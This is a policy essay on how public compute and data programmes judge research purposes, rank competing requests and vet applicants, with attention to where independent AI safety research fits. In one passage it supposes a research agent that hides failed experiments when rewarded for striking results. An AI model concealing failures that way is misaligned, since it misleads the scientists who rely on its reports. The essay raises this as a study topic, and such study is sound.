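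The second dispute concerned race science, the attempt to show that racial groups differ by nature in traits such as intelligence. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that the campaign group Hope not Hate had secretly recorded members of a network that promotes such claims talking about having obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence that the network had accessed volunteers' records.

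If UK Biobank was right, its reviewers never approved the network's purpose, so the case is little evidence of how well they judge applications. It does show two limits of reviewing an applicant's purpose. Reviewers judge a plan the applicant wrote, and an applicant with an unwelcome aim can describe the same analysis as a study of genes and education. Approved researchers also publish summary results, which anyone can then reuse for any purpose. Many volunteers would feel misled by such a use even if every approval had followed the rules.

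UK Biobank could write a list of forbidden uses, such as setting insurance prices. Volunteers would then know what they had agreed to, and reviewers would have a firmer standard than their own idea of the public interest. But a list written in 2006 would have missed most of what worries people now, and banning a whole industry would also exclude its useful research, such as studies of why some groups die younger. In June 2026 the charity committed to a full review of its access procedures, including how it oversees applications and whether to punish misuse more severely, so the public-interest test may change before it reopens.

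### A purpose test for AI safety

NAIRR has already tried something like a purpose test for safety. Its first call, in early 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* gives examples of what counted, including testing and evaluating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, defending them against attack, and assuring that they align with "societal values" and meet safety guarantees. The list also includes "improving accuracy, validity, and reliability", which covers almost any work to improve an AI product.

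The wording has since moved away from safety. A later list on the Argonne page still had a focus area on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". The current list ties NAIRR's goal of interpretability, security and trust to methods that "enable scientific discovery". A generous reviewer would accept an alignment project under that goal, but one who read it literally might expect the project to advance scientific discovery too. The evaluator has a stronger case, because Michael and Middelkoop give benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of what NAIRR is for. In Britain, a Gateway applicant must explain how her project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. Safety isn't one of the missions, but UKRI's suggested topics include algorithms that resist attack.

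Any test of this kind has to account for safety research that can also make AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network has to get the best performance she can from it, and the software she builds to do this may be just as useful to an attacker. Developers can also use a benchmark, even a good one, as a training target.

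Selecting projects by topic would therefore admit too many. It would be better to ask applicants which failure they are worried about and what result would change their minds. A group testing a remedy for flattery in chatbots can answer both questions in two sentences. The questions would screen out a team that is building a faster coding assistant and mentions safety in the last paragraph of its application, because it could not answer them.

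The reviewer would then ask what the project adds to what developers can already do. Retraining an existing open-weight model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed adds little, while a method that halves the cost of training adds a lot, whatever its authors intended. Reviewers will disagree about these judgements. A signed statement is probably enough for a request of Gateway size, and outside readers are probably needed only for the largest requests and for work on dangerous abilities. UK Biobank's trouble with insurers is also a reason to name a few excluded uses in advance, such as developing a commercial product or releasing a working attack before the developer has had time to respond.

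A programme with few GPU-hours to give could reasonably ask each applicant whether a developer would fund the project anyway, and favour those who can explain why not. Developers already have a reason to pay for methods that make their models more obedient and reliable. They have less reason to pay for an outsider to repeat their safety tests, or to find out that a popular remedy doesn't work. Some researchers would object to penalising capability gains at all, because they think a safety method often has to make models more useful to be adopted, and that the committee would end up funding work nobody uses. That is a fair argument against rejecting every project with a commercial benefit, but a much weaker one for giving public GPU-hours to projects that developers already have a reason to fund.

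## How competing requests are ranked

The US Department of Energy received 142 proposals for the 2026 round of INCITE, its yearly competition for time on its largest supercomputers, and approved 75. Reviewers rated 88 per cent of the proposals as worth supporting (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, 2026), so about 50 of those got no time. Programmes with too few hours can ask experts to rank the proposals, limit a call to certain themes, have applicants score each other and draw lots, or reserve hours for a favoured group. Safety teams usually compete with people from other fields, so their chances depend a good deal on the method used.

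### Expert panels

INCITE allocates up to 60 per cent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), another competition, allocates up to 30 per cent, and the directors of the two computing centres allocate the remaining 10 per cent.

INCITE's reviewers (109 for 2026) sit in panels that each cover one scientific field. A lead reviewer and two others read each proposal, then the panel discusses and ranks it. Specialists from both centres also check whether the team's software can use the machine efficiently. A committee of the centres' managers combines the results and can cut a project's hours to make room for others. INCITE (2024) sets no fixed weights for the two assessments, but a project cannot win on technical readiness alone.

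INCITE counts time in node-hours. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and each Frontier node has four GPUs.

| Machine | Node-hours requested for 2026 | Node-hours awarded | Requested for each hour awarded | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 | 780,000 |
| Polaris (a smaller machine, not on offer for 2027) | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 | 150,000 |

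The median Frontier award is 2.8 million GPU-hours, twice the largest regular award on Isambard-AI, although Frontier's chips are older. INCITE accepted 46 per cent of new proposals for 2026, up from a historical rate of a quarter to a third. These odds are better than many researchers would expect, but few safety groups have a project of the right size.

The size of the job also matters, because applicants have to show that they cannot do the work on any other machine. This is hard for most evaluation research. An evaluator who puts 100,000 test questions to a model can divide them among many small machines, because no answer depends on another. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that loosely connected runs probably won't qualify if a smaller machine could finish them in a reasonable time. An alignment team would have a better case if it wanted to train a large model several times from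 scratch, changing the training data each time to find the source of an unwanted behavior.

Federal rules also bar users from keeping personally identifiable information on these machines, or information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The rules would exclude most raw records of chatbot conversations. They probably also exclude tests of whether a model can help someone build such a weapon, because any help the model gave would be forbidden information.

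INCITE is unusually open in other ways. It invites researchers from any country, whoever funds them (INCITE, 2025). The self-employed researcher abroad, whom NAIRR and AIRR exclude, might therefore be eligible, though she would have to persuade a panel that she could make good use of about two million GPU-hours. She would also have to wait, since proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026 and the winners start on 1 February. The directors' 10 per cent is a more realistic place to begin, because the centres accept requests for it all year and use some of it to help newcomers prepare their software.

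ALCC gives government officials more influence. According to the US Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information*, outside experts review the proposals, but programme managers from across the department choose the winners, based on the reviewers' comments and the priorities of their agency and offices. They look for scientific merit, relevance to the department's mission and the potential to bring in new users. The department's *Call for Proposals* lists 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for the year to June 2027. In July 2025 the department gave 56 projects over 38 million node-hours, an average of about 680,000 each (*Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025). An alignment team would count as a new kind of user, but it would still need an official to accept that work on chatbots is relevant to the department's mission.

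Expert panels are good at telling a sound fusion simulation from a flawed one, and the average INCITE award is worth several million dollars, which easily justifies the cost of a panel. Comparing proposals across fields is much harder. INCITE's committee has to choose between the favourites of panels that have read different proposals, and it has no common measure for the value of a better fusion reactor and a more honest chatbot. INCITE can send a proposal to an additional panel on data and AI, which would help an alignment team. But the AI projects among the 2026 highlights use AI to do other science. For example, a University of Michigan team received a million node-hours on Aurora to build models for materials research.

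### Calls with a theme

A programme can avoid some of these comparisons by choosing a theme in advance. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 call gave priority to safety research and said that other work, including projects in healthcare, the environment and education, would be considered only "secondarily". A group that wanted to make models easier to interpret therefore did not have to argue that its work mattered more than a cancer study.

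NAIRR judged proposals on six criteria: fit with the theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the computers, the team's experience and its estimate of the resources required. None measured how much a project might reduce the risks from AI, and NAIRR expected teams to finish within six months. An experienced group with a modest new benchmark could therefore beat a newcomer with a better idea that might take two years to test. These rules were reasonable for a pilot that had borrowed its machines and needed early results, but they favoured evaluation over slower alignment work.

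NAIRR's preference for safety research didn't last, so a doctoral student who chose her subject because of the 2024 call could have seen the priorities change before she finished her thesis.

The Department of Energy's newer programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to speed up science with AI, and President Trump's administration wants it to double the country's scientific productivity. The first call covered 21 challenge topics and 99 focus areas, according to Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission RFA Town Hall Today at Noon* (2026). In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports these selections and says the winners get computing time on the programme's platform. The first-year total had reached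 297 by October, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Safety research could still fit into a programme like this. Scientists who let an AI system design and run experiments need to know whether it reports failures honestly, and an alignment team could study that with a fusion laboratory. Work on how chatbots treat ordinary users would be much harder to fit in.

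Themes are easy to introduce, since they need no new machines or law, and just as easy to drop. They suit a short burst of work on a neglected problem, but research that takes five years needs a more stable arrangement.

### Applicants who score each other

For AIRR's largest awards in 2026, UKRI and the British government had applicants review each other's applications, a method known as distributed peer review. For a call in November 2025, UKRI had instead appointed a panel of AI researchers, other scientists and supercomputing experts.

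The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could supply running nonstop for a year. The full amount would cover 160 projects at the minimum size of 50,000 GPU-hours, or five at the maximum of 1.4 million.

UKRI first checks that each proposal is eligible and on topic, then sends every applicant up to five proposals from other teams. Applicants have three to four weeks to score each one from one to five stars and explain the score. They judge whether the project fits the priority fields and promises credible results, and whether it is ambitious, is new, or offers an opportunity that depends on AIRR. They also judge whether the team has used GPUs before and needs more of them, and how it will handle ethical issues. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline. Under the UK government's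 *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), applicants can also lose their place for consistently giving poor scores without good reasons, and they may not use generative AI to write their reviews.

UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has first claim on the hours, with a random draw if its requests exceed the budget. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again by random draw if necessary, and the bottom tier gets nothing. Officials from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade make the final decision, so a high score or success in the draw does not guarantee an award.

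An applicant who reviews other proposals might be tempted to mark down a rival. UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), written for an earlier route, says the agency prevents this by assigning reviewers to different pools from the applicants they review. In the 2026 call, each pool also has its own share of the hours. If a researcher in pool A unfairly gave one star to a proposal in pool B, this would free up hours only for other applicants in pool B. However, small pools make large awards harder to accommodate. If each pool had 2 million GPU-hours, a single award of 1.4 million would use up 70 per cent of a pool.

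Separate pools do not remove every conflict of interest. Businesses can apply, so an employee of a model developer could be asked to review a proposal to attack that developer's product. UKRI considers obvious conflicts when it assigns reviews, and reviewers can declare others. An applicant planning such work should probably tell UKRI about possible conflicts in advance.

UKRI justifies distributed review mainly on speed and workload. It also cites two British reviews of research funding, from 2022 and 2023, that encouraged funders to try new methods. The UK Metascience Unit, a UKRI team that studies how to fund research better, has tried distributed review in several calls and is testing it in others this year, according to UKRI (2026), but UKRI's guidance for applicants gives no results from these trials. AIRR applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August,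 less than six weeks later, while INCITE applicants wait over seven months.

Some applicants have less time for reviewing than others. In guidance for an August funding call on explainable AI, UKRI (2026) acknowledges that the duty to review can be hard on early-career and part-time researchers, and it lets other members of their teams do the reviews. The duty would burden a six-person evaluator more than a large university group.

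Noise in peer scores is a reason to combine them with a lottery. If scores for the same proposal vary with a standard deviation of one star, the average of five independent scores has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 stars, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.63. If one proposal deserves half a star more than another, the weaker one will still come out ahead about one time in five. If the real difference is a quarter of a star, this happens more than one time in three. A strict ranking of the middle tier would therefore depend partly on chance anyway, and an open lottery at least gives close competitors equal odds.

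A draw can also help unfamiliar work, because a proposal only has to reach the middle tier to have a chance. But it doesn't correct a prejudice that most reviewers share. If the reviewers are materials scientists who all think an alignment project belongs in another call, their average score will be low however many UKRI asks, and the project will end up in the bottom tier.

The lottery could provide some of the missing evidence. Winners and losers of a fair draw among similar proposals differ only by chance, so UKRI could compare what the two groups publish over the next few years and estimate how much the computing time contributed. It could also have an appointed panel score a sample of the same proposals to find out whether applicants judge as well as experts. The results would be rough with a few dozen projects, but they would be better evidence than the current arguments about workload.

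### Does alignment count as scientific discovery?

Five of the six priority fields in AIRR's 2026 call (engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology) clearly exclude most safety research. The sixth, "AI for scientific discovery", is broader. It includes new algorithms and software tools, AI-assisted ways of working, data collection and early-stage AI products, and the government says this list is not complete.

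A new method for training models to follow instructions qualifies as a novel algorithm if the call is read literally. The rest of the call suggests a narrower reading, because the government asked for projects that use GPUs to accelerate discovery in the priority fields. UKRI had already described the same area in November 2025 as new models and virtual systems for automated science. A reviewer could reasonably ask what an alignment project would help scientists discover.

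Projects about AI systems that do science would be the most likely to pass review. A team might train a research agent to analyse experiments, reward it for striking results, and measure how often it hides failures. Medical researchers and materials scientists would see why this mattered to them. A team with a method for reducing flattery in chatbots could present it as a way to stop an AI assistant from agreeing with a scientist's mistaken theory, but it would then have to run some tests on scientific questions.

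Evaluators have a weaker case. Testing whether an open-weight model can break into computer networks accelerates discovery only in the sense that the results are new knowledge, which is true of research on any subject. The ethics criterion doesn't help them much either, because it covers how a team handles the ethical issues raised by its own project, so a proposal gets no extra credit for being about safety.

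A safety team can therefore enter this call if it is willing to adapt its project. Some adaptation does no harm, and working with scientists may produce better tests. But if every team has to shift its questions towards the interests of fusion and drug researchers, the call will not support work on problems that appear only in other uses of AI. It would be simpler for UKRI to list safety and evaluation among the examples under "AI for scientific discovery", so that reviewers at least know the subject is eligible.

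### Reserved tracks

The current British approach comes from the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which DSIT, the government's science department, published in July 2025. DSIT wanted AIRR to support national priorities, prefer "big bets over small wins", decide quickly, remain open to all without spreading its computing hours thinly, and respond to emergencies. It criticised earlier programmes for putting more emphasis on keeping machines busy than on results.

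The principle of quick decisions would help independent safety researchers test new models before developers replace them. But the preference for big bets hurts small evaluators, whose most useful result may be that a popular safeguard fails an inexpensive test. DSIT mentions AI safety alongside climate science and the life sciences as a subject of important breakthroughs, but leaves it out of the examples for its mission-driven science track.

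DSIT guaranteed computing time for safety work inside the government. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has a dedicated track for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing dangers from the most advanced systems. The Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and projects, has another. Each body decides how to use its share and doesn't have to compete in the open calls. The roadmap's plans for the two tracks don't give the size of either share, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, said at the time that more detail was needed.

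The Sovereign AI Unit's choices show how freely a body can use a reserved track. Its first call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open for one week and invited university and public-sector researchers to propose work on fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, or defence and national security. By April 2026 the unit had turned to start-ups. The government named six companies and said the unit was discussing access with around 30 more. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the companies' access at around £20 million a year. If a GPU-hour were worth £2, that would be 10 million GPU-hours, more than the entire open access call.

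AISI controls its own computing hours, so it could in principle share some with outside researchers. That would be the quickest way to get public computing to independent evaluators in Britain, and AISI's staff are better placed than a panel of fusion scientists to judge their proposals. But the evaluators would then depend on a government body for their hours, and the same government has partnerships with the model developers Anthropic and Cohere to gain what DSIT calls a UK "stake" in advanced AI. A critic of those companies might therefore prefer another source, even if AISI acted in good faith.

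The government can also pause other users' work in an emergency, and DSIT's examples include public health threats and security scenarios. A pause would do little harm to an alignment team that saves its progress during a long training run, but an evaluator with two weeks to test a new model could lose the whole project. The same power might help safety researchers. If a widely used open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, the government could free part of Isambard-AI for the people studying it. AISI would probably get priority, so an outside group that wanted to take part would do well to arrange that beforehand.

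### Should outside safety research have its own share?

Britain thus reserves time for government safety work and for start-ups, while independent safety researchers compete in calls designed for other sciences. Reserving a small share for them would correct this and take little time from other users. Five per cent of Isambard-AI's maximum yearly output would be about 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough for 48 projects of 50,000 GPU-hours each. The CREATE AI Act would require NAIRR to set aside a similar share with a broader scope, but does not specify its size.

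One argument for reserving a share for independent safety research is that this work is likely to have fewer sponsors than its value would justify. A company that finds a better battery material can sell it, and a patient group may campaign for research on its disease. But a test that exposes a flaw in a popular model would benefit people scattered among its users, and the developer may prefer that nobody runs it. A stable share would also let a group plan for several years without having to check whether each new call has changed theme.

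Many scientists would object that time on public machines should go to the best proposals from any field. INCITE already turns away dozens of good projects a year, and reserving hours for safety would leave fewer for other work, such as cancer research. These scientists would argue that open competition is enough, because strong safety proposals will win time and weak ones shouldn't get it.

This objection would be convincing if reviewers could compare fields fairly. AIRR's criteria reward results in the priority sciences, so its reviewers don't try to, and an excellent safety project can lose because it is about safety. The objection is stronger in an open competition without a theme, where reserving a share for safety would require evidence that safety proposals do worse than their quality deserves. Programmes could help to settle whether they do by publishing how many safety proposals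 they receive, how reviewers score them and how many succeed.

Since 2022, INCITE has committed 10 per cent of its hours to another group, researchers who earned their doctorates within the last ten years and have never led an INCITE project. The usual panels review these proposals without giving extra credit for career stage, and the managers then consider the good ones separately. For 2026, reviewers rated 33 of the 37 early-career proposals (89 per cent) as worth supporting, almost the same share as for all proposals. Thirteen won awards, and together they received 16 per cent of the hours, well above the guaranteed 10 per cent. A reserved share evidently need not lower standards, but the early-career researchers might have done nearly as well without one, so their success doesn't prove that the guarantee helped.

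It is harder to decide which safety projects are good. A panel can check whether an experiment is sound, but nobody can measure how much a new interpretability method reduces the chance of a disaster, and counting papers or benchmarks is a poor substitute. Managers of a reserved share would have to rely on judgement, and the field is small enough that many reviewers would know the applicants. It is similarly hard to predict which projects in fundamental physics will matter, but programmes still give them computing time. The uncertainty is a reason to keep the share small and include some reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security.

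Relabelling is probably the most serious practical danger. Once a programme reserves hours for safety, more applicants will describe their work as being about trust, and "trustworthy" is an easy word to add to a proposal. INCITE (2025) used the word to describe an award of 780,000 node-hours on Frontier for AI models of molten salts. The project may be excellent, and scientists have good reason to want reliable models, but it isn't research on whether AI systems do what people intend.

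A programme can limit this by defining the share narrowly. It could require each project's main result to be a finding about how an AI system behaves or a test of a method for controlling it, which would exclude projects whose main result is about salts, proteins or the weather. Reviewers would still misjudge some borderline cases, such as a study of whether medical models express uncertainty, but those mistakes would be tolerable because the share is only five per cent of a machine.

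The share might also go unused in some years, because few safety groups are ready to run projects of 50,000 GPU-hours. ALCC already reallocates idle time. Under the US Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10 per cent of its hours by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of the remainder, which ALCC then offers to other projects. If AIRR applied a similar rule to a safety share, unclaimed hours could return to the general pool every few months, and the cancer researcher would lose only the time that safety teams used.

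## Security checks on researchers and institutions

Programmes check the identities of a team's members before the team can use its allocation. They vet people and institutions to catch impostors and to exclude anyone who might sell the compute or data they receive or pass it to a hostile government. Holders of sensitive data have more reason to be thorough than compute providers, because they cannot recall a stolen copy.

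### UK Biobank's checks in order

UK Biobank first checks the applicant's identity, whether she works for a genuine research organisation, and her record in health research. The process is the same for universities, charities and companies. Her institution needs its own approval, which requires a track record of legitimate health research. This requirement exposes a fake institute with no publications, but it also counts against a real charity founded last year.

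The campaign group medConfidential doubts that UK Biobank's staff check applicants very thoroughly. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), the group complains that the charity treated TikTok as a US company, although the applicant was a holding company in the Cayman Islands and its researcher worked elsewhere.

Software then compares each researcher and institution with British, American and EU sanctions lists. UK Biobank keeps monitoring them after registration in case a government adds a name. Its sanctions policy also excludes anyone who is located, or whose institution is located, in Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. According to medConfidential (2025), which cites the Guardian, UK Biobank once sent data to an organisation that was already under sanctions, the kind of match that software should catch.

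China is not on the list. British research funders sent senior staff to a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese scientists to use the data. UK Biobank has also discussed "certain categories of applicants" with the government's security advisers, but does not say which ones.

Applicants who pass these checks submit their research plan, and staff scientists refer difficult cases to an Access Committee. The institution signs a non-negotiable contract. Since 2024, each researcher has also had to complete training, including a course on confidentiality, before accessing the data.

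Some checks continue for as long as the project runs. Every year the institution tells UK Biobank who has access and declares that it is keeping to the contract. UK Biobank suspends institutions that don't comply. Its staff also compare the project's publications with the approved plan and look for authors who never registered. They ask the institution to explain any they find, since an unregistered author may have only helped with the writing or may have used the data without permission.

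An application to UK Biobank took about 19 weeks in 2020, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020), and UK Biobank hoped to cut this to 12. That time included the review of the research plan, so security checks took up only part of it. Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' *Requesting access to the UK Biobank through SDCA’s project* (2026) warned Danish researchers that registration alone could take a few weeks. UK Biobank's guide to its review process doesn't mention an appeal.

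The checks will probably get slower. In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), told existing users that they would regain access only with up-to-date training, annual reports and proof of deletion. UK Biobank also plans a full review of researchers' and institutions' identity, qualifications and ability to manage data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

### Birthplace, passport and location

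The US Department of Energy also considers where a person was born. Its rules apply to anyone without US citizenship, including permanent residents. Under its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), most foreign researchers at its laboratories submit a CV that lists every job since they were 18 and has no gaps in the past ten years. People with ties to the countries the department is most concerned about fill in a separate questionnaire. A US citizen must approve each access request. Approval lasts up to four years, or up to two for people from countries on the department's sensitive list.

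Berkeley Lab, one of the department's laboratories, tells staff to allow 60 days for a foreigner who was born in a sensitive country, is a citizen of one or has ties to an organisation there. Nobody can speed up the review, and the host hears nothing until it is decided. Other foreigners wait about 21 days for their requests to be processed, but can start work before the department has approved them. A Canadian born in Shanghai therefore has to go through the longer review, though an American born there needs no check. If the Canadian later wants to work at a different laboratory, she has to pass its review too.

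The department is less strict with people who only use its computers. Users of its open research facilities, which include the centres that run Frontier and Aurora, are exempt from an extra review of sensitive technologies that would otherwise go up to an Under Secretary. Berkeley Lab also applies the rules differently to remote users, depending on the system.

A sixty-day security check takes about 90 times as long as the median wait for an ACCESS decision. The delay matters less for INCITE, whose applicants already wait over seven months for their projects to begin. It causes more trouble when a team loses its engineer halfway through an allocation and the replacement's birthplace triggers the check.

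Export controls also limit who may log in from abroad. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, denies accounts to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria on these grounds. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) also requires project leaders to approve each member's account and to report any change in the research plan so that the laboratory can reconsider how export controls apply. These rules limit INCITE's invitation to researchers from every country.

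The Genesis Mission may go further. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 requires the Department of Energy to vet users and collaborators to the highest standards, but lets the department decide the procedure. A foreign researcher on a winning team should expect at least the checks that the department's laboratories already carry out.

Britain relies more on the applicant's employer. The UK government's application form for AIRR's largest awards includes a section on "trusted research and innovation", which means protecting research from theft or misuse, especially by hostile states. Reviewers don't score this section. British security agencies publish advice to help universities judge foreign partners, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*, a record of ministers' answers. Any checks before this year's first projects had to fit into the call's timetable of under six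 weeks.

American health agencies have moved towards bans. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH, the main US funder of medical research, barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases with two days' notice. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month restricts transfers of bulk genetic data to the same six countries, according to Yang's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*. Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025) notes that the rule also covers foreign companies with owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate.

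Applicants from other countries still need approval from federal employees to use NIH's databases. In December 2025, NIH proposed that other repositories of sensitive data from NIH-supported research also confirm users' identities, review requests in advance and restrict access from the six countries (NIH, 2025).

NIH's ban depends on where the institution is, so it blocks a British citizen at a university in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen at Stanford from using the databases. The Department of Energy would put both on its slower track. The British government's approach is looser. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) sets out issues for publicly funded data holders to consider when they receive applications from abroad, which suggests case-by-case decisions.

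| Check | Who decides | How long it takes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Staff, with an Access Committee for difficult cases | About 19 weeks in 2020, including scientific review | None in its guide to the process |
| Department of Energy, foreign nationals | Head of the field office, or the laboratory director if delegated | At Berkeley Lab, about 60 days for sensitive countries and 21 for others | None in Berkeley Lab's guide |
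| Export controls at Oak Ridge | The laboratory, under federal rules | Automatic refusal for four countries | Little to argue about, since the list is fixed |
| AIRR open access call | UKRI and government officials | Within the overall decision | None in the call guidance |
| NIH country ban | NIH | In force since 4 April 2025 | None in the notice |
| Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Left to the department | Left to the department |

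The last column is the most worrying for independent research. If officials refuse an evaluator on security grounds and give no reasons, she can't tell whether they found a real risk, confused her with someone else or objected to her last paper.

### What vetting misses

The UK Biobank records that appeared for sale in April came from projects that had passed every check. UK Biobank traced three listings to Chinese hospitals. At one, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee gained access through a registered researcher's account. The hospitals are UK Biobank's only source for both accounts of what happened.

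The third case is less clear. A screenshot in the listing pointed to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset the hospital later obtained from the seller came from another hospital's project. UK Biobank still banned Chao-Yang and its partner, and may reconsider when the investigation ends.

A deeper background check on the two account holders would have helped only if it could reveal who lends out passwords. UK Biobank now requires a second proof of identity at login. This stops a thief who has only the password, but a researcher who lends a colleague her password can also share the code from her phone. Slow vetting can encourage account lending, and some laboratories might do it less if adding a colleague took a day instead of several weeks.

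Honest users also cause leaks. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have uploaded volunteers' records along with it. A check on their careers would not have predicted these leaks.

Annual reports have a similar weakness, because the institution writes them. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted UK Biobank data after their contracts ended. Many probably deleted the files and ignored the reminder, but UK Biobank can't tell which ones kept copies. A commentator for the Science Media Centre called UK Biobank's old arrangement a weakness "built on trust".

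Vetting still keeps out people under sanctions and crude impostors, and it gives the programme someone to hold responsible. Because UK Biobank had contracts with the hospitals, it knew whom to write to when the listings appeared. A hospital that may lose access for all its researchers also has a reason to supervise them, although such a ban punishes many people who did nothing wrong.

A programme has to monitor users to learn how they behave after approval. OLCF tells users to expect no privacy on its machines and reserves the right to read any file. The Department of Energy also reopens a foreign researcher's case if it learns something relevant about her. The responsible office has 30 days to decide whether to suspend her, and a further 45 days, half the length of a three-month allocation, to make a suspension permanent or lift it.

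Monitoring can also affect a research team's independence. A team that withholds its proposal from a donor's staff should also check who can read its files once the work begins.

### For and against country rules

The best reason to consider a scientist's country as well as her record is that a government can force her to hand over data, however honest she is. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In *Statement for the Record*, Moreau (2026) told a US commission on China that the Chinese authorities treat genetic data as a strategic national asset. China also bars foreign organisations from collecting its citizens' genetic material, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*. An American official can fairly ask why Chinese researchers should have access to American genetic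 data when China restricts foreign access to its own.

Volunteers seem to care about this too. When British newspapers reported that researchers in China were using UK Biobank, 166 people withdrew from the study. The sale listings were a much more serious event. A month after they became public, they had led to 158 confirmed withdrawals, and another 109 people were still undecided. These numbers are tiny compared with the 500,000 volunteers, but a health database depends on people's willingness to stay in it.

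Critics of country bans object that they stop research. NIH closed 21 databases to researchers in China and five other countries and halted projects elsewhere that had collaborators there, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). The databases cover subjects such as dementia, mental illness and cancer. Scientists in China used the cancer statistics especially heavily, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. In Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects*, experts predicted that important collaborations would suffer, but they spoke within days of the ban, before anyone could measure the damage.

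*Genomic Data as a National Strategic Resource* warns that, in the longer term, excluding foreign researchers undermines the reciprocity that shared genetic data depend on. This argument is persuasive for countries that share freely with each other, but weaker for China, which restricted its own data years before the American ban.

Nationality is also a very poor guide to what one person will do. Suppose 10 of UK Biobank's 22,000 users would leak data. An excellent test that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would still flag about 220 honest researchers, so only about one in 25 of the people flagged would leak data. A country rule is much cruder, because it flags everyone in the country and misses every leaker outside it.

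A ban on Chinese institutions would probably have prevented the three April listings, since all of them led back to China. But UK Biobank found them by searching a Chinese website after a tip-off, and that search would not have found a seller in the US. The tip came from a researcher who was probably in China, and a ban might have left UK Biobank with fewer people willing to warn it.

The two sides are partly worried about different things. Country rules address pressure from a state and do little about a dishonest student. They make most sense for data or models that a hostile government wants and can't easily get elsewhere, such as half a million genomes or the weights of a powerful closed model. Governments can also be more selective. *Navigating the data sharing implications of national security policies*, a brief from GA4GH, an alliance that promotes genetic data sharing, covers measures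 including Canada's 2024 policy on "affiliations of concern". The policy withholds grants for sensitive technology from researchers with ties to listed institutions, mostly ones connected to foreign militaries and security services. A similar list probably wouldn't have stopped the hospitals in the April case, but it would exclude far fewer people than country rules do, and it would address a threat that governments take more seriously.

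### Checks that would suit safety research

AI safety groups often recruit internationally, and some are too new to have an institutional track record. Copying UK Biobank's checks would therefore exclude some of the people a safety programme most needs, while copying the Department of Energy's would delay others by two months. How strict the checks should be depends on what a project could give to someone who would misuse it.

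Ordinary interpretability work on an open-weight model puts very little at risk, because the model is already public and the team will publish its findings. The main thing to steal is computing time, and a hostile state could easily buy as much from a commercial cloud as a Gateway award provides.

For independent AI safety research, a programme needs to confirm each user's identity, screen them against sanctions lists and have an employer or host institution take responsibility for them. It should ask about birthplace or nationality only where the law requires it. It could assess a new organisation on its members' previous work instead of the organisation's own. Every user should have a personal account with two-factor authentication, and the programme should add new team members within a day or two so that nobody needs to borrow a login. An hour of training could cover passwords and what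 not to publish. The programme could also watch for unusual use, such as an interpretability project that starts training a large model.

Tests of dangerous abilities need more checks, because the results may be harmful even if the model is public. A reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon is worth stealing, and a model retrained to remove its safeguards may be too. The programme should approve named people for a named project and take up references from specialists who know those people's work. It should ask whether anyone else pays them, including AI developers. As at Oak Ridge, any change of plan should trigger a new review. The team should work in a secure research environment where staff inspect files before releasing them, since vetting alone would not have stopped the April leaks.

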